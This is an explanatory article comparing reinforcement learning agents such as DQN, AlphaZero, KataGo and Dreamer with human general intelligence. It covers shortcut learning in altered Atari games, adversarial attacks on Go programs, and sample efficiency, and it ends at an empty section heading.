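# The gap between reinforcement learning systems and general human intelligence

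## How game-playing systems learn, and what they are compared with

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by acting, without being shown the right move. After it acts, it receives a number, called the reward, that reflects how well things went, and a training algorithm shifts it towards actions that brought more reward. Researchers had worked on the idea for decades before it reached the public, mostly through games. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat the top Go professional Lee Sedol by four games to one. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020), experts in computer games had expected play at that level to be at least ten years away. Later programs beat a champion chess engine and outscored a human benchmark on all 57 Atari video games in the field's standard test.

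Each of those programs had trained only on the game it played. A person who plays chess well can also learn a card game in an evening and find their way around an unfamiliar city. The size of the gap between these two kinds of competence depends on how the programs learn and how one defines general intelligence.

### The reward loop in one small game

In reinforcement learning, a system called the agent interacts with an environment, which is whatever responds to the agent's actions. At each step the agent receives an observation and a reward and picks an action, and the environment then returns the next observation and reward.

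The AI theorists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter use a playground slide as an example in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). In a simplified version, the agent starts at the bottom of the slide and has two actions. If it rests, it gets 1 point and stays where it is. If it climbs, it gets no points, but on the next step it slides back down, whatever it does, and gets 16 points. The agent observes only whether it is at the top or the bottom.

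An agent that cares only about the next reward will rest forever, because 1 beats 0. To do better it has to count later rewards too, and the usual way to do that is the discounted return:

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here r_t is the reward at step t, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 0.7 counts for about 0.42 if it is ten steps away and about 0.004 if it is a hundred steps away. So γ sets how far ahead the agent effectively looks, which is about 1/(1 − γ) steps, or 20 in this case.

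A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action from what it has observed. "Always rest" is a policy, and so is "climb whenever you are at the bottom". A value function gives, for each situation, the return that the agent can expect from there on. Take γ = 0.9. From the bottom of the slide, resting forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which comes to 10, while climbing every time is worth about 75.8. (Resting wins only for an absurdly short-sighted agent, with γ below 1/15.)

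Nobody hands the agent these numbers, so it has to estimate them from play. Many algorithms estimate a slightly different quantity, the action value Q*(s, a), which is the best return the agent can expect after taking action a in situation s. It obeys the Bellman equation:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a') \,\right]$$

In this equation, the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, averaged over the possible next states s′. An agent can learn from this by moving its estimate of the left side slightly towards the right side, calculated from the reward and state it has just observed.

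Suppose the agent on the slide starts with every estimate at zero, picks the action with the highest estimate nine times out of ten, and otherwise picks at random. At first it mostly rests, and the estimate for resting rises towards 10. Eventually it climbs the slide on a random pick. Climbing gives no reward, so its estimate stays at zero, but sliding down gives a reward of 16, so the estimate for being at the top rises to at least 16. The next time the agent climbs by chance, the rule raises the estimate for climbing to at least 0.9 × 16 = 14.4. That is more than resting can ever earn, so from then on the agent climbs whenever it isn't picking at random.

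Here, credit has to pass back only one step. In a real game, thousands of steps can separate an action from the points it earns, and the agent may need a great many tries before credit reaches that action. This is one reason such agents use so much experience.

### Atari from pixels

The slide has two situations, so a small table can hold all the estimates. An Atari game has far too many possible screens for that. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) replaced the table with a neural network. The agent, called a deep Q-network or DQN, received the screen image, the set of joystick actions, a signal when the game ended, and the change in score as its reward, but no description of the game. During training, every increase in score counted as +1 and every decrease as −1, so that one learning rate would suit every game.

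The program shrank each image to 84 by 84 grey pixels and stacked the last four, so that the input showed movement. The network then estimated a value for each available action. The agent's actions were all random at first, and the researchers reduced the random share to one in ten over the first million frames. The program also kept the last million steps in a "replay memory" and trained on random samples from it. Successive frames look nearly alike, and a network that trains on them in order can get stuck in a loop where its current actions determine what it sees and therefore what it learns.

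DQN beat earlier learning methods on six of seven games and a human expert on three. It used the same network design and settings for every game but was trained separately on each. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) estimated that training takes about a week per game on one graphics processor, so covering all 61 games in their set would take more than a year.

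### Self-play and search

Board games allow a different approach because a program can store the exact rules and use them to look ahead. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) presented AlphaZero in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. It starts from a network with random weights. Given a board position, the network outputs a probability for each legal move and a number that estimates how the game will end.

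Before each move, the program searches by simulating 800 lines of play from the current position. It favours moves that the network rates as likely and good and that the search has not tried much yet, and it usually plays the move it visited most. The same network plays both sides (self-play), so the opponent is always about as strong as the learner.

When the game ends, training moves the network's estimate of the outcome towards the actual result, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. It also moves the network's move probabilities towards the share of visits that the search gave each move. The search plays better than the network alone, so the network learns to predict the search's results directly, and the next round of search starts from better predictions. For chess, the DeepMind team ran this for 44 million games, which took nine hours on some 5,000 specialised chips.

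AlphaZero's developers describe it as starting with no knowledge except the rules, which is nearly right. It had a perfect simulator of the game for its search, inputs and outputs laid out to fit the board, a cap on the length of games, and exploration noise scaled to the typical number of legal moves. The developers also trained a separate instance for each game. The chess network can select only from 4,672 encoded chess moves, so it cannot place a Go stone.

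### What "superhuman" meant

AlphaZero was called superhuman at chess because it beat another program, not because it had played people. In 100 games against Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion, it won 28, drew 72 and lost none. Chess programs had been ahead of the best humans for two decades, so beating the best program was enough to show superhuman play. In shogi (Japanese chess) it played another champion program, Elmo, and in Go it played an earlier version of DeepMind's own system. These matches are very strong evidence of playing strength.

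The Atari claims are softer. Researchers there compare an agent's score with the score of a human tester, after subtracting what random button-pressing earns. Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, the paper on the first agent to pass the tester on all 57 games, give the human-normalised score as:

$$\text{HNS} = \frac{\text{agent score} - \text{random score}}{\text{human score} - \text{random score}}$$

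A score of 0 means random play and 1 means parity with the tester. The same paper also reports a capped average, which counts scores above 1 as 1 and scores below 0 as 0, because a few very high scores can hide several near 0 in a plain average. For example, MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, scored about 275 on the game Beam Rider and roughly 0 on Venture.

Human-normalized scores (HNS) above 1 are also hard to compare between games. In Skiing, random play scores −17,098, the human tester −4,337 and perfect play −3,272, so a perfect agent would reach an HNS of only about 1.08.

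Toromanoff and colleagues call the human tester a beginner. They put the world records for 58 games through the same formula, which sets the tester's score at 100%, and the median record was 4,400%. Rainbow, a strong agent of the time, had a median of 200% on this scale but only about 4% when measured against the records. Part of that gap comes from playing time, since people set the records over several hours and the usual tests stop after 30 minutes. But when Toromanoff and colleagues all but removed the time limit, Rainbow's median was still below 3%. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) also found reinforcement learning agents far from superhuman when judged against the records. "Superhuman on Atari" is therefore best read as "better than a casual player on each game, after a great deal of practice on that game".

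### Two definitions of general intelligence

Both kinds of "superhuman" refer only to skill at the game in question. Judging ability beyond that game requires a definition of general intelligence, and two have been especially influential.

Legg and Hutter collected definitions from psychologists and boiled them down to an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formal version is a weighted sum:

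$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

The agent is π. The sum runs over the set E of all environments μ that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so simpler environments count more, though every environment has some weight.

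"Universal Intelligence: A Definition of Machine Intelligence" scores an agent by its expected reward across all computable environments, with simpler environments weighted more heavily. One of its examples is Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Deep Blue's expected reward in chess is very high, but chess is one complex environment with a tiny weight, and Deep Blue gets almost no reward in the others. A crude program that records which actions led to reward after which observations would get a higher total score, because it learns simple regularities in almost any environment.

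Like Deep Blue, AlphaZero's trained chess network plays only chess. Judged by its learning algorithm instead, AlphaZero is more general, since the algorithm learned three games. But its search needs the exact rules in advance, and most environments do not provide them. Majeed (2021), in *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning*, grants that DQN, AlphaZero and MuZero can adapt, but only within a special class of environments.

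Nobody can compute an agent's exact score under this definition, because nobody can compute K exactly. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) favours the wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor (prefer the simplest explanation) behind the weights. The definition is even more awkward for comparisons with people. Legg and Hutter concede that humans might not score especially well, because so much of the brain is specialised for the human senses.

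The researcher François Chollet, in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), instead defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns what it already knows and what it experiences into new skills over some range of tasks, with more credit for tasks that differ more from those it has met. Chollet treats skill as the output of intelligence, so a network that has finished training on one game is a "skill program", and any intelligence belongs to the process that produced it.

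The argument for this is that enough practice can produce skill even in a system that barely generalises. A program could store every situation it meets and, in a new one, repeat whatever worked in the nearest stored match. It would have hardly any ability to generalise, but with unlimited practice it would master any video game, because it would eventually have a close match for every situation that can arise. Chollet's real-world example is OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the computer game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of play. When OpenAI let the public play against it, ordinary players found reliable ways to beat it within days.

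AlphaZero looks poor by this measure too. Someone who played ten games of chess a day for sixty years would finish about 219,000. AlphaZero needed two hundred times as many and learned only chess from them.

Chollet ties the measure to tasks that humans can do and rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt at a single absolute scale. The test tasks therefore have to represent all the others. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares rival definitions of general AI, raises the worry that the accompanying puzzle tests measure aptitude for that class of puzzle rather than general intelligence. Chollet's definition is still the more useful one for studying how machines differ from people, because its point of comparison is an ordinary person facing a new problem.

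### The abilities in question

"Efficient at acquiring skills" is still a rather abstract phrase, and four more concrete abilities make it easier to test.

Adaptability is the ability to continue performing well when a familiar task changes. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) found that Atari agents did much worse on simplified versions of the games they had trained on.

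Rapid learning, technically called sample efficiency, means reaching a given level of performance from little experience. Working out the rules of an unfamiliar game while playing it is a demanding form of rapid learning. A learner that forgets old skills as it gains new ones loses much of the benefit.

Creativity is harder to define. A workable definition is producing strategies or ideas that are both new and good, but this doesn't specify to whom they must be new. AlphaZero found the twelve most common human chess openings without learning from human games, so they were new to AlphaZero but already known to human players.

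A complete agent supplies its own perception, goals, memory and plans instead of receiving them from a designer. Humans are an example. According to Majeed, they discard most of what their senses deliver, form a mental model to suit the task, and plan at any level from a muscle movement to a whole undertaking. AlphaZero's designers gave it the encoded board, the goal of winning and an exact model of the game, and it learned judgement within those limits.

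### Two families of agent

The agents described so far are from-scratch agents, which start with random weights and learn only from their environment. By 2026 there is a second family, pretrained agents, whose results look very different. They build on a model that has first learned from human data, usually a large language model. Developers often train them further by reinforcement learning, for instance on mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers. In a new game, a pretrained agent usually keeps its weights fixed and improves by reasoning over a record of what has happened so far, which is called in-context adaptation.

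Comparisons with people are uneven for both families, in different ways. Chollet lists things that humans seem to be born expecting: that the world consists of lasting objects, that some of them pursue goals, that small quantities can be counted, and that space has a geometry. An agent trained from scratch has none of these expectations and must learn everything from the score. A pretrained agent has absorbed more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, including plenty about games. Human players also start with years of life experience.

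*Reason to Play* (Csaba, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compares people, agents trained from scratch and pretrained models on the same games. The games were small grid worlds with unstated rules, which 32 adults had learned to play in a brain scanner. The people solved 75% of the levels they encountered. A DQN-type agent trained from scratch solved 28%, with settings the researchers had tuned separately for each game. The best of eight pretrained models solved 65% and the weakest 11%.

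The difference in speed was larger still. The researchers measured how far each system's distribution of steps to a first win was from the human distribution, with 0 meaning identical. The from-scratch agents scored 3.07 and 3.22, reflecting orders of magnitude more experience, while the pretrained models scored between 0.28 and 0.65. The pretrained models, however, were given a text description of the grid and some general hints about how such games work. They were also worse than people at using what they had found. Some replayed their first winning route even after their own reasoning had found a shorter one.

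In other tests from 2026, pretrained agents came close to human performance on unfamiliar games, though they usually trailed the best human players. In *DiG-bench* (2026), a set of 70 games about discovering rules, the strongest model beat 50, while at least one person beat each game on a first attempt. On the ARC-AGI-3 games, the *Twin* (2026) system reached 93.3% using software that let the model write and test its own simulation of each game.

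*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests people and AI agents on 20 text games whose hidden rules are unfamiliar or go against common sense. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch earns a promotion and hard work does not. The best human player's peak scores averaged 84.3, compared with 80.1 for the best agent and 75.1 for the five best human players. Over all attempts, the agent averaged 61.0 and the top player 53.5.

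## Adapting when a mastered game changes

Comparing people and agents on unfamiliar games tests several abilities at once, such as seeing, guessing rules and planning. A narrower test is to change one detail of a game that an agent already plays well and measure the effect on its score. The most informative changes make the game easier, because added difficulty then can't explain a lower score.

### The paddle and the ball

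In Pong, two paddles knock a ball back and forth. A player scores when the other misses, and the first to 21 points wins. The agent controls one paddle, and a simple routine in the game controls the other, moving it up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below it. As a result, the opponent's paddle is almost always roughly level with the ball.

To return a shot, the agent has to get its paddle level with the ball, which it can do by following either the ball or the opponent's paddle. Both rules lead to nearly the same moves and earn nearly the same reward, and the training algorithm uses only the reward to choose between them. The rule the network learns therefore depends on which object's position is easier to extract from the pixels. The ball's position is probably harder to extract, since the ball is only a pixel or two across once the image has been shrunk to 84 by 84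 pixels, and the paddle is several times larger.

Researchers use the term "shortcut" for a cue, like the opponent's paddle, that predicts reward in training but isn't what the task is about. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, discovered this one while building agents whose decisions a person can read. They then hid the opponent's paddle from an ordinary agent that had learned from pixels, though the paddle still played as before. The agent had scored highly, but now it could no longer even catch the ball.

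A common diagnostic tool had not revealed the problem. It draws a heat map of the parts of the image that influence the network's choice, and for this agent the map highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect for a sensible player. The map shows which pixels matter, but finding out what the network does with them requires changing the game.

### Editing the games

In May 2025, Blüml and colleagues expanded this one test into a systematic study. The source code of the Atari games isn't public, so they changed the games through working memory, where numbers represent things such as positions, speeds and colours. For Pong, they found the number for the ball's horizontal speed. Whenever it was positive, meaning the ball was heading for the agent, their software overwrote the opponent's height with its previous value. In this version, which they called the "lazy enemy", the opponent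 stands still until the agent has hit the ball back, which if anything makes it easier to beat.

The same method stopped the traffic in Freeway, where a chicken crosses a highway. It removed the monkeys and their coconuts from Kangaroo, lined up the drifting ice floes in Frostbite, and moved the shields in Space Invaders three pixels to the right. The full collection, HackAtari, has more than 200 variations of over 30 games.

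The study used 32 variations of 17 games and six agents that learned from pixels. Four were DQN and its descendants C51, M-DQN and i-DQN. PPO is a popular method that adjusts the policy directly, in small steps. In IMPALA, many copies of the agent play in parallel and send their experience to a single learner. Each agent had trained for 200 million frames on the original game only, which is about 39 days of non-stop play at 60 frames a second. With the networks now fixed, the researchers ran 30 games on the original and 30 on each variation. (For C51 they could find trained networks for only 12 of the games.)

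They also recruited people online to play 15 of the games, with one variation each. A participant practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes that counted, and then played the variation for 15 minutes. Blüml and colleagues give the size of this group as 134 in one place and 128 in another. The smaller figure leaves out those of the original 160 people who stopped playing or had technical trouble. Either way, that is eight or nine people per game.

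The main measure is the change in performance relative to random play:

$$\text{PC} = \frac{(M_{\text{new}} - R_{\text{new}}) - (M_{\text{old}} - R_{\text{old}})}{|M_{\text{old}} - R_{\text{old}}|}$$

M is the player's score and R is the score from pressing buttons at random, each on the old or new version of the game. In Pong, the score is the player's points minus the opponent's, and random play gets about −20.6. When the opponent became lazy, DQN's score fell from 19 to −15. Its points above random fell from 39.6 to 5.6, a loss of 86%, so its PC is −0.86. The human participants' score rose from −15.2 to −12.2, a 55% gain in points above random.

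### People improved and most agents collapsed

People did better on the changed version in 13 of the 15 games. They did slightly worse in Bank Heist, where the change added police cars that chase the player but also raised the reward for a robbery, and clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze was new. The agents' scores mostly fell, often to the level of random play. Some examples, with the original score first:

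| Game and change | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Kangaroo, dangers removed | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Frostbite, ice floes lined up and still | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball coloured red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Pong, lazy opponent | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Space Invaders, shields moved three pixels | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
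| Ms. Pac-Man, new maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

IMPALA held up best of the six, but it lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15 games. One of the ten was Bowling, where IMPALA's raw score rose from 45 to 62 but counted as a loss because performance is measured relative to random play, which scored 90 on the changed version. IMPALA's average over all 32 variations still stayed above human level, defined as the professional tester's score on the unaltered games. This was possible because IMPALA started far ahead of the tester on many games and kept most of that lead on some, such as Space Invaders and Star Gunner, and because the average is an interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarters of the results.

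Percentages make weak players look better than they are, and the participants were not good at Atari, so the raw scores matter too. In lazy Pong, the participants lost by about 12 points on average, and the DQN, whose performance had collapsed, lost by 15. IMPALA outscored the participants in 12 of the 15 original games. On the changed games, the participants outscored IMPALA in 10, though only narrowly in Boxing, Freeway and Ms. Pac-Man.

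Some of the human improvement must be ordinary practice, because everyone played the variation last, after almost half an hour on the original, and could keep learning while playing it. The human scores also varied widely, with a 95% confidence interval of 1,369 to 15,306 for the changed Frostbite. I would not rely on any single human gain, but human practice can't explain why an agent that crossed a busy highway 31 times crossed it only 8 times when the cars stood still.

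### Agents that see objects

Part of the problem is that a network learning from pixels has no concept of a ball. One remedy is to give the agent a list of objects instead of the raw image, as Delfosse and colleagues did with the agents they built for their Pong study. Their system first turns each frame into objects with positions, sizes and colours, then uses a fixed set of functions to compute relations between them, such as distance and speed. A small network learns to choose actions from those relations, and the researchers then convert the network into a decision tree that a person can follow.

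This lets people repair a shortcut by hand. In Pong, researchers removed the opponent's paddle from the distance calculations, which forced the agent to rely on the ball and fixed the problem. The repair worked only because someone had already noticed the shortcut and knew which cue the agent should use.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) tests a milder version of this approach, in which agents still receive an image but everything except the objects is masked out. Blüml and colleagues tested six object-based agents, covering both kinds, in the HackAtari study. Colour changes hardly affected them. When the player's boxer turned red in Boxing, pixel-based PPO's score fell from 99 to −1, while every object-based agent kept at least 85% of its score. The decision-tree agents lost less than 30% on 9 of the 15 games, and about 20% overall.

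Object-based agents could still fail when a change affected how the game works. In a version of Kangaroo without dangers, all six scored zero, as did PPO. An agent can know where the objects are without knowing which of them matter.

*JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, supports the general pattern. The team rewrote more than 45 Atari games from scratch so that researchers can edit the rules directly and run the games much faster. They trained PPO on 15 of these games and tested it on a wider range of changes, including new sprites and altered dynamics. Performance fell under most changes, even simplifications. The agents also found the same shortcuts in the rewritten Kangaroo and Bank Heist as in the originals, so the shortcuts are unlikely to be accidents of one piece of software. The team warns that some changes alter the goal or the best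 strategy, and a lower score then means less.

### Weak strategies that beat superhuman Go programs

The Atari studies alter the game, while *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) keeps the rules and the program the same and changes only the opponent. Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns by self-play and search much as AlphaZero does.

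Their adversary trained in a similar way, with two differences. It played against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of itself and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Because it started with random weights and would have lost every game against the full program, the researchers first trained it against an early, weak version of KataGo and moved to stronger versions as it began to win.

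A Go game ends when both players pass, and the first adversary exploited this by getting KataGo to pass while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. It was trained with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. After a simple fix that forbids KataGo from passing too early, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

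The researchers then trained a second adversary against the fixed program, which found a more serious weakness. In Go, a player captures stones by surrounding them. The adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the whole ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often collapses only one move before the capture.

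The adversary's win rate depends on how much KataGo searches, measured in "visits", roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. At 4,096 visits, where KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, the adversary won 97% of games. At 10 million visits, which would take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, it still won 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

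The adversary beats KataGo but loses easily to human amateurs who would have no chance against KataGo.

People can copy the attack. Kellin Pelrine, the research team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then used the method without computer help. Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and won even after giving it nine free stones, a head start that would let a professional beat anyone. Other players have since beaten several more top programs the same way. Wang and colleagues say human experts can carry out the attack, so a casual player shouldn't expect to manage it without study. Defending against it is much easier. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) write in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that people can easily explain the defense to novices.

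### Attempts to harden the programs

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where a ring attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning. After Wang and colleagues trained it further against the updated program, the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different ring attack.

Tseng and colleagues tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was KataGo's own, after another year of such training. The second was nine rounds of training KataGo against the latest adversary and then training a new adversary against the improved KataGo. The third was a different type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small local patches. Its developer had suggested that this taught it a local way of judging whether a group is safe, and that this method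 fails on big rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program that uses a transformer, which can relate distant points directly, to about the level of top human players.

All three lost to newly trained adversaries:

| Program under attack | Type of attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | ring | 10 million | 72% |
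| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | new ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, more such training | two-stone gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024, more again | larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of arms race | new ring | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer program | new ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The two-stone gift is a new kind of mistake in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, expecting to recapture, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. KataGo trained under that rule, and its network even receives an input that marks the moves the rule forbids.

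After the arms race, KataGo lost only a few percent of games to attacks it had met before, and one new adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits won just 4% at 4,096. But each new ring worked because it differed slightly from earlier ones. For human players, the differences are subtle and no ring is harder to defend against than another. Since the transformer program had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself is the cause. An agent that only plays against itself may never see the positions that would expose its mistake.

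### Do these agents understand the games?

Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents pick the right actions for the wrong reasons. The evidence is strong for Pong, where the researchers removed a specific cue they suspected the agents relied on, and performance collapsed. For most of the other variations, they know only that the score dropped, which could have other causes. A network may have used good cues in training and still produce nonsense when the screen looks unlike anything it has seen.

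In Kangaroo, the player is meant to climb to a stranded joey but also earns points for punching monkeys. The agents learned to fight, and they scored nothing when the monkeys were removed. The scoring is partly at fault, because it did reward fighting.

People's prior knowledge of things like balls and cars explains only part of the gap. The object-based agents partly test this, because they are given one important piece of that knowledge. It fixed their problems with colour but left most of the others.

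A more serious objection is that the agents had no reason to learn anything better. In 200 million frames of ordinary Pong, they were never penalised for following the paddle. Agents trained on many varied levels tend to cope better with new ones, so the HackAtari results reflect the training as much as the learner. KataGo is the best reply to this objection, because its developer trained it on ring positions and it learned to handle those rings but not rings in general. However, ring positions made up well under 1% of its training games. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack takes little compute, and they think training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually remove the weakness.

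Humans have blind spots too. The participants got worse at Ms. Pac-Man when the maze changed. Blüml and colleagues suggest that participants may have learned a safe route that didn't carry over, which would be a shortcut, though they also suspect fatigue. Human Go champions may well have weaknesses that someone could find by playing thousands of practice games against a frozen copy of them, but nobody has ever been able to do this.

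A human player who loses a big ring of stones will look out for rings in the next game. KataGo's weights stay fixed between games, so it kept losing to the same trick. When it played without search, the adversary won all 1,048 games. The Atari comparison also partly reflects this difference in the ability to keep learning, since the participants could adapt during their 15 minutes with the new version and the agents could not.

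So the evidence supports a narrower claim than "no understanding": a high score on the training game isn't enough to tell which cues an agent relies on, and different agents can learn different things from the same game. IMPALA's performance in Pong barely changed against the lazy opponent, even though it was the weaker Pong player to begin with.

### Pretrained agents

A pretrained agent could in principle notice that the cars have stopped and walk across, as the participants did. Altered Atari games would test this, but the first difficulty is that pretrained agents haven't mastered the ordinary versions.

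*AtariBench* (2026) tested models that take images as well as text, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 20 unaltered Atari games in runs of 30 seconds. Trained PPO agents, available for 16 of the games, came first on 14, though newer models have since been released. A model's poor score on a changed game could therefore reflect slow or clumsy control rather than a failure to adapt. Delfosse and colleagues propose using JAXtari to test whether a pretrained model's common sense carries over to altered games, but so far they have reported results only for PPO.

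## Learning from few attempts

The agents in the HackAtari study had each played a game for about 926 hours before Blüml and colleagues modified it. The human participants had played the original for less than half an hour, so the agents had roughly 2,000 times as much practice.

The factor of 2,000 doesn't measure sample efficiency, because the agents and the participants didn't end up equally skilled. Most of the agents were far better at Pong than the participants, for example. To compare sample efficiency, researchers can count the frames each player needs to reach the same score, or give every player the same number of frames and compare scores.

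### The two-hour test

Atari 100k, a benchmark that Łukasz Kaiser and colleagues proposed in 2020, gives an agent 100,000 decisions in each of 26 games, starting from scratch in each one. Each chosen action repeats for four frames, so the budget is 400,000 frames, or 1.85 hours of play, per game. That is close to the practice time of about two hours per game that DeepMind gave the human tester whose scores define a human-normalised score of 1.

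In Pong, random play scores −20.7 and the human tester scored 14.6, a difference of 35.3 points. After 1.85 hours of play, the agent MuZero scores −6.7, which is 14 points above random, so its human-normalised score is 14/35.3, or 0.40. Its successor EfficientZero scores 20.1, for a human-normalised score of 1.16.

The test is easier for agents than its name suggests. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) point out in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* that its 26 games don't require advanced exploration or memory. *Simple, Good, Fast* (2025) notes that the games are also deterministic, so the same actions always lead to the same result. An agent can therefore do well partly by memorising a sequence of actions. Many researchers begin each game with a random pause to make this harder.

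### Replaying the same experience

A system can need less experience if it learns more from each step of play. DQN already does this to some extent by reusing steps stored in its replay memory. Its replay ratio, the number of training updates per step of play, is 0.25, so it would make only 25,000 updates in 100,000 steps, or about two hours of play. BBF ("Bigger, Better, Faster"), a 2023 descendant of DQN, does best with a ratio of 8, which gives 800,000 updates from the same amount of play. If each update uses the usual 32 stored steps, BBF trains on each step about 256 times and DQN about 8 times.

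Heavy reuse of experience can also cause problems. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that can inflate an agent's value estimates. If firing a shot earns a point, training raises the estimated value of firing in that frame. The next frame looks almost the same, so the estimate for firing rises there too. The Bellman update then picks firing as the best next action and adds its inflated value to the point just earned, which pushes the first estimate up again. If the agent replayed only this step, the estimate would climb towards r/(1 − γ), where r is the reward and γ is the discount factor. With r = 1 and γ = 0.99, that limit is 100, even though the shot is worth only one point.

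Their fix stops the update from picking the same action again immediately after a reward. It clearly helped on the game Alien but made little difference on three others, and sometimes slightly hurt performance. They also tried replay ratios of 1, 2, 4 and 8 on those four games. Bank Heist kept improving with more replay, while Breakout did best with little. On Alien and Amidar, a ratio of 4 beat lower ratios, but 8 could be too high.

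BBF copes with heavy replay by periodically resetting parts of its network, shrinking its weights slightly at each update, and training the network to predict its own internal description of future frames. This extra task lets the network learn from every frame, including the many in which the score doesn't change.

Simply making the network bigger doesn't work. Feigenbaum and colleagues compared BBF, which has about 39 million weights, with a version widened to about 210 million and with a group of five BBF networks that average their value estimates (195 million weights in total). Averaging helps because the Bellman update always takes the highest estimate, which is often the one with the largest upward error, and averaging five estimates cancels some of that error. The interquartile mean was 0.84 for BBF, 0.72 for the widened network and 0.96 for the group. BBF's figure is lower than usual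 because all three used a replay ratio of 2 to save computing. Reducing the amount of play needed often takes more computing. Here, the group used about 8 times as much graphics-processor time as BBF, and the widened network used 14 times as much.

### Practising inside a learned model

An agent can also practise in a simulation that it has learned itself. This simulation, called a world model, predicts how the environment will respond to each action. The best-known agents that do this are those in the Dreamer series, by Danijar Hafner and colleagues.

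Dreamer plays the real game and stores what happens. It uses this data to train a world model that compresses each frame into a short code and predicts the next code and the reward from the current code and an action. The policy then trains on imagined play. The model starts from a stored situation and predicts 15 steps ahead, and the policy learns from the predicted rewards. The improved policy then plays the real game and collects new data, which Dreamer uses to correct the model's errors.

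The main risk is that errors pile up. If each predicted step had a 5% chance of going wrong, more than half of all 15-step sequences would contain a mistake. *EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) suggests that 15 steps may be too many for this reason.

This line of agents has improved steadily on Atari 100k. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) lists mean human-normalised scores of 0.33 for SimPLe, which Kaiser and colleagues introduced with the test, 1.12 for DreamerV3, and 1.46 for DIAMOND, whose world model generates full images. Two papers from early 2025 report slightly higher scores for their agents, 1.645 in *Simulus* and 1.62 in *Learning Transformer-based World Models with Contrastive Predictive Coding*.

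Dreamer's most famous result came from Minecraft, a game in which players explore and build in a 3D world. Getting a diamond takes a long chain of steps, from chopping wood to making an iron pickaxe and digging deep underground. In April 2025, Scientific American reported that Dreamer was the first AI system to get one without any demonstration of how to play. However, the researchers gave it one point for each of 12 milestones along the way. Dreamer took about nine days of continuous play to find its first diamond, while an expert human takes 20 to 30 minutes.

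Dreamer learns slowly, but the main aim of *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* was to avoid adjusting an algorithm's settings for each new kind of task. An expert usually needs a lot of time and computing to make these adjustments when moving a reinforcement learning algorithm from, say, video games to robots. Dreamer used the same settings on more than 150 tasks.

### Searching with a learned model

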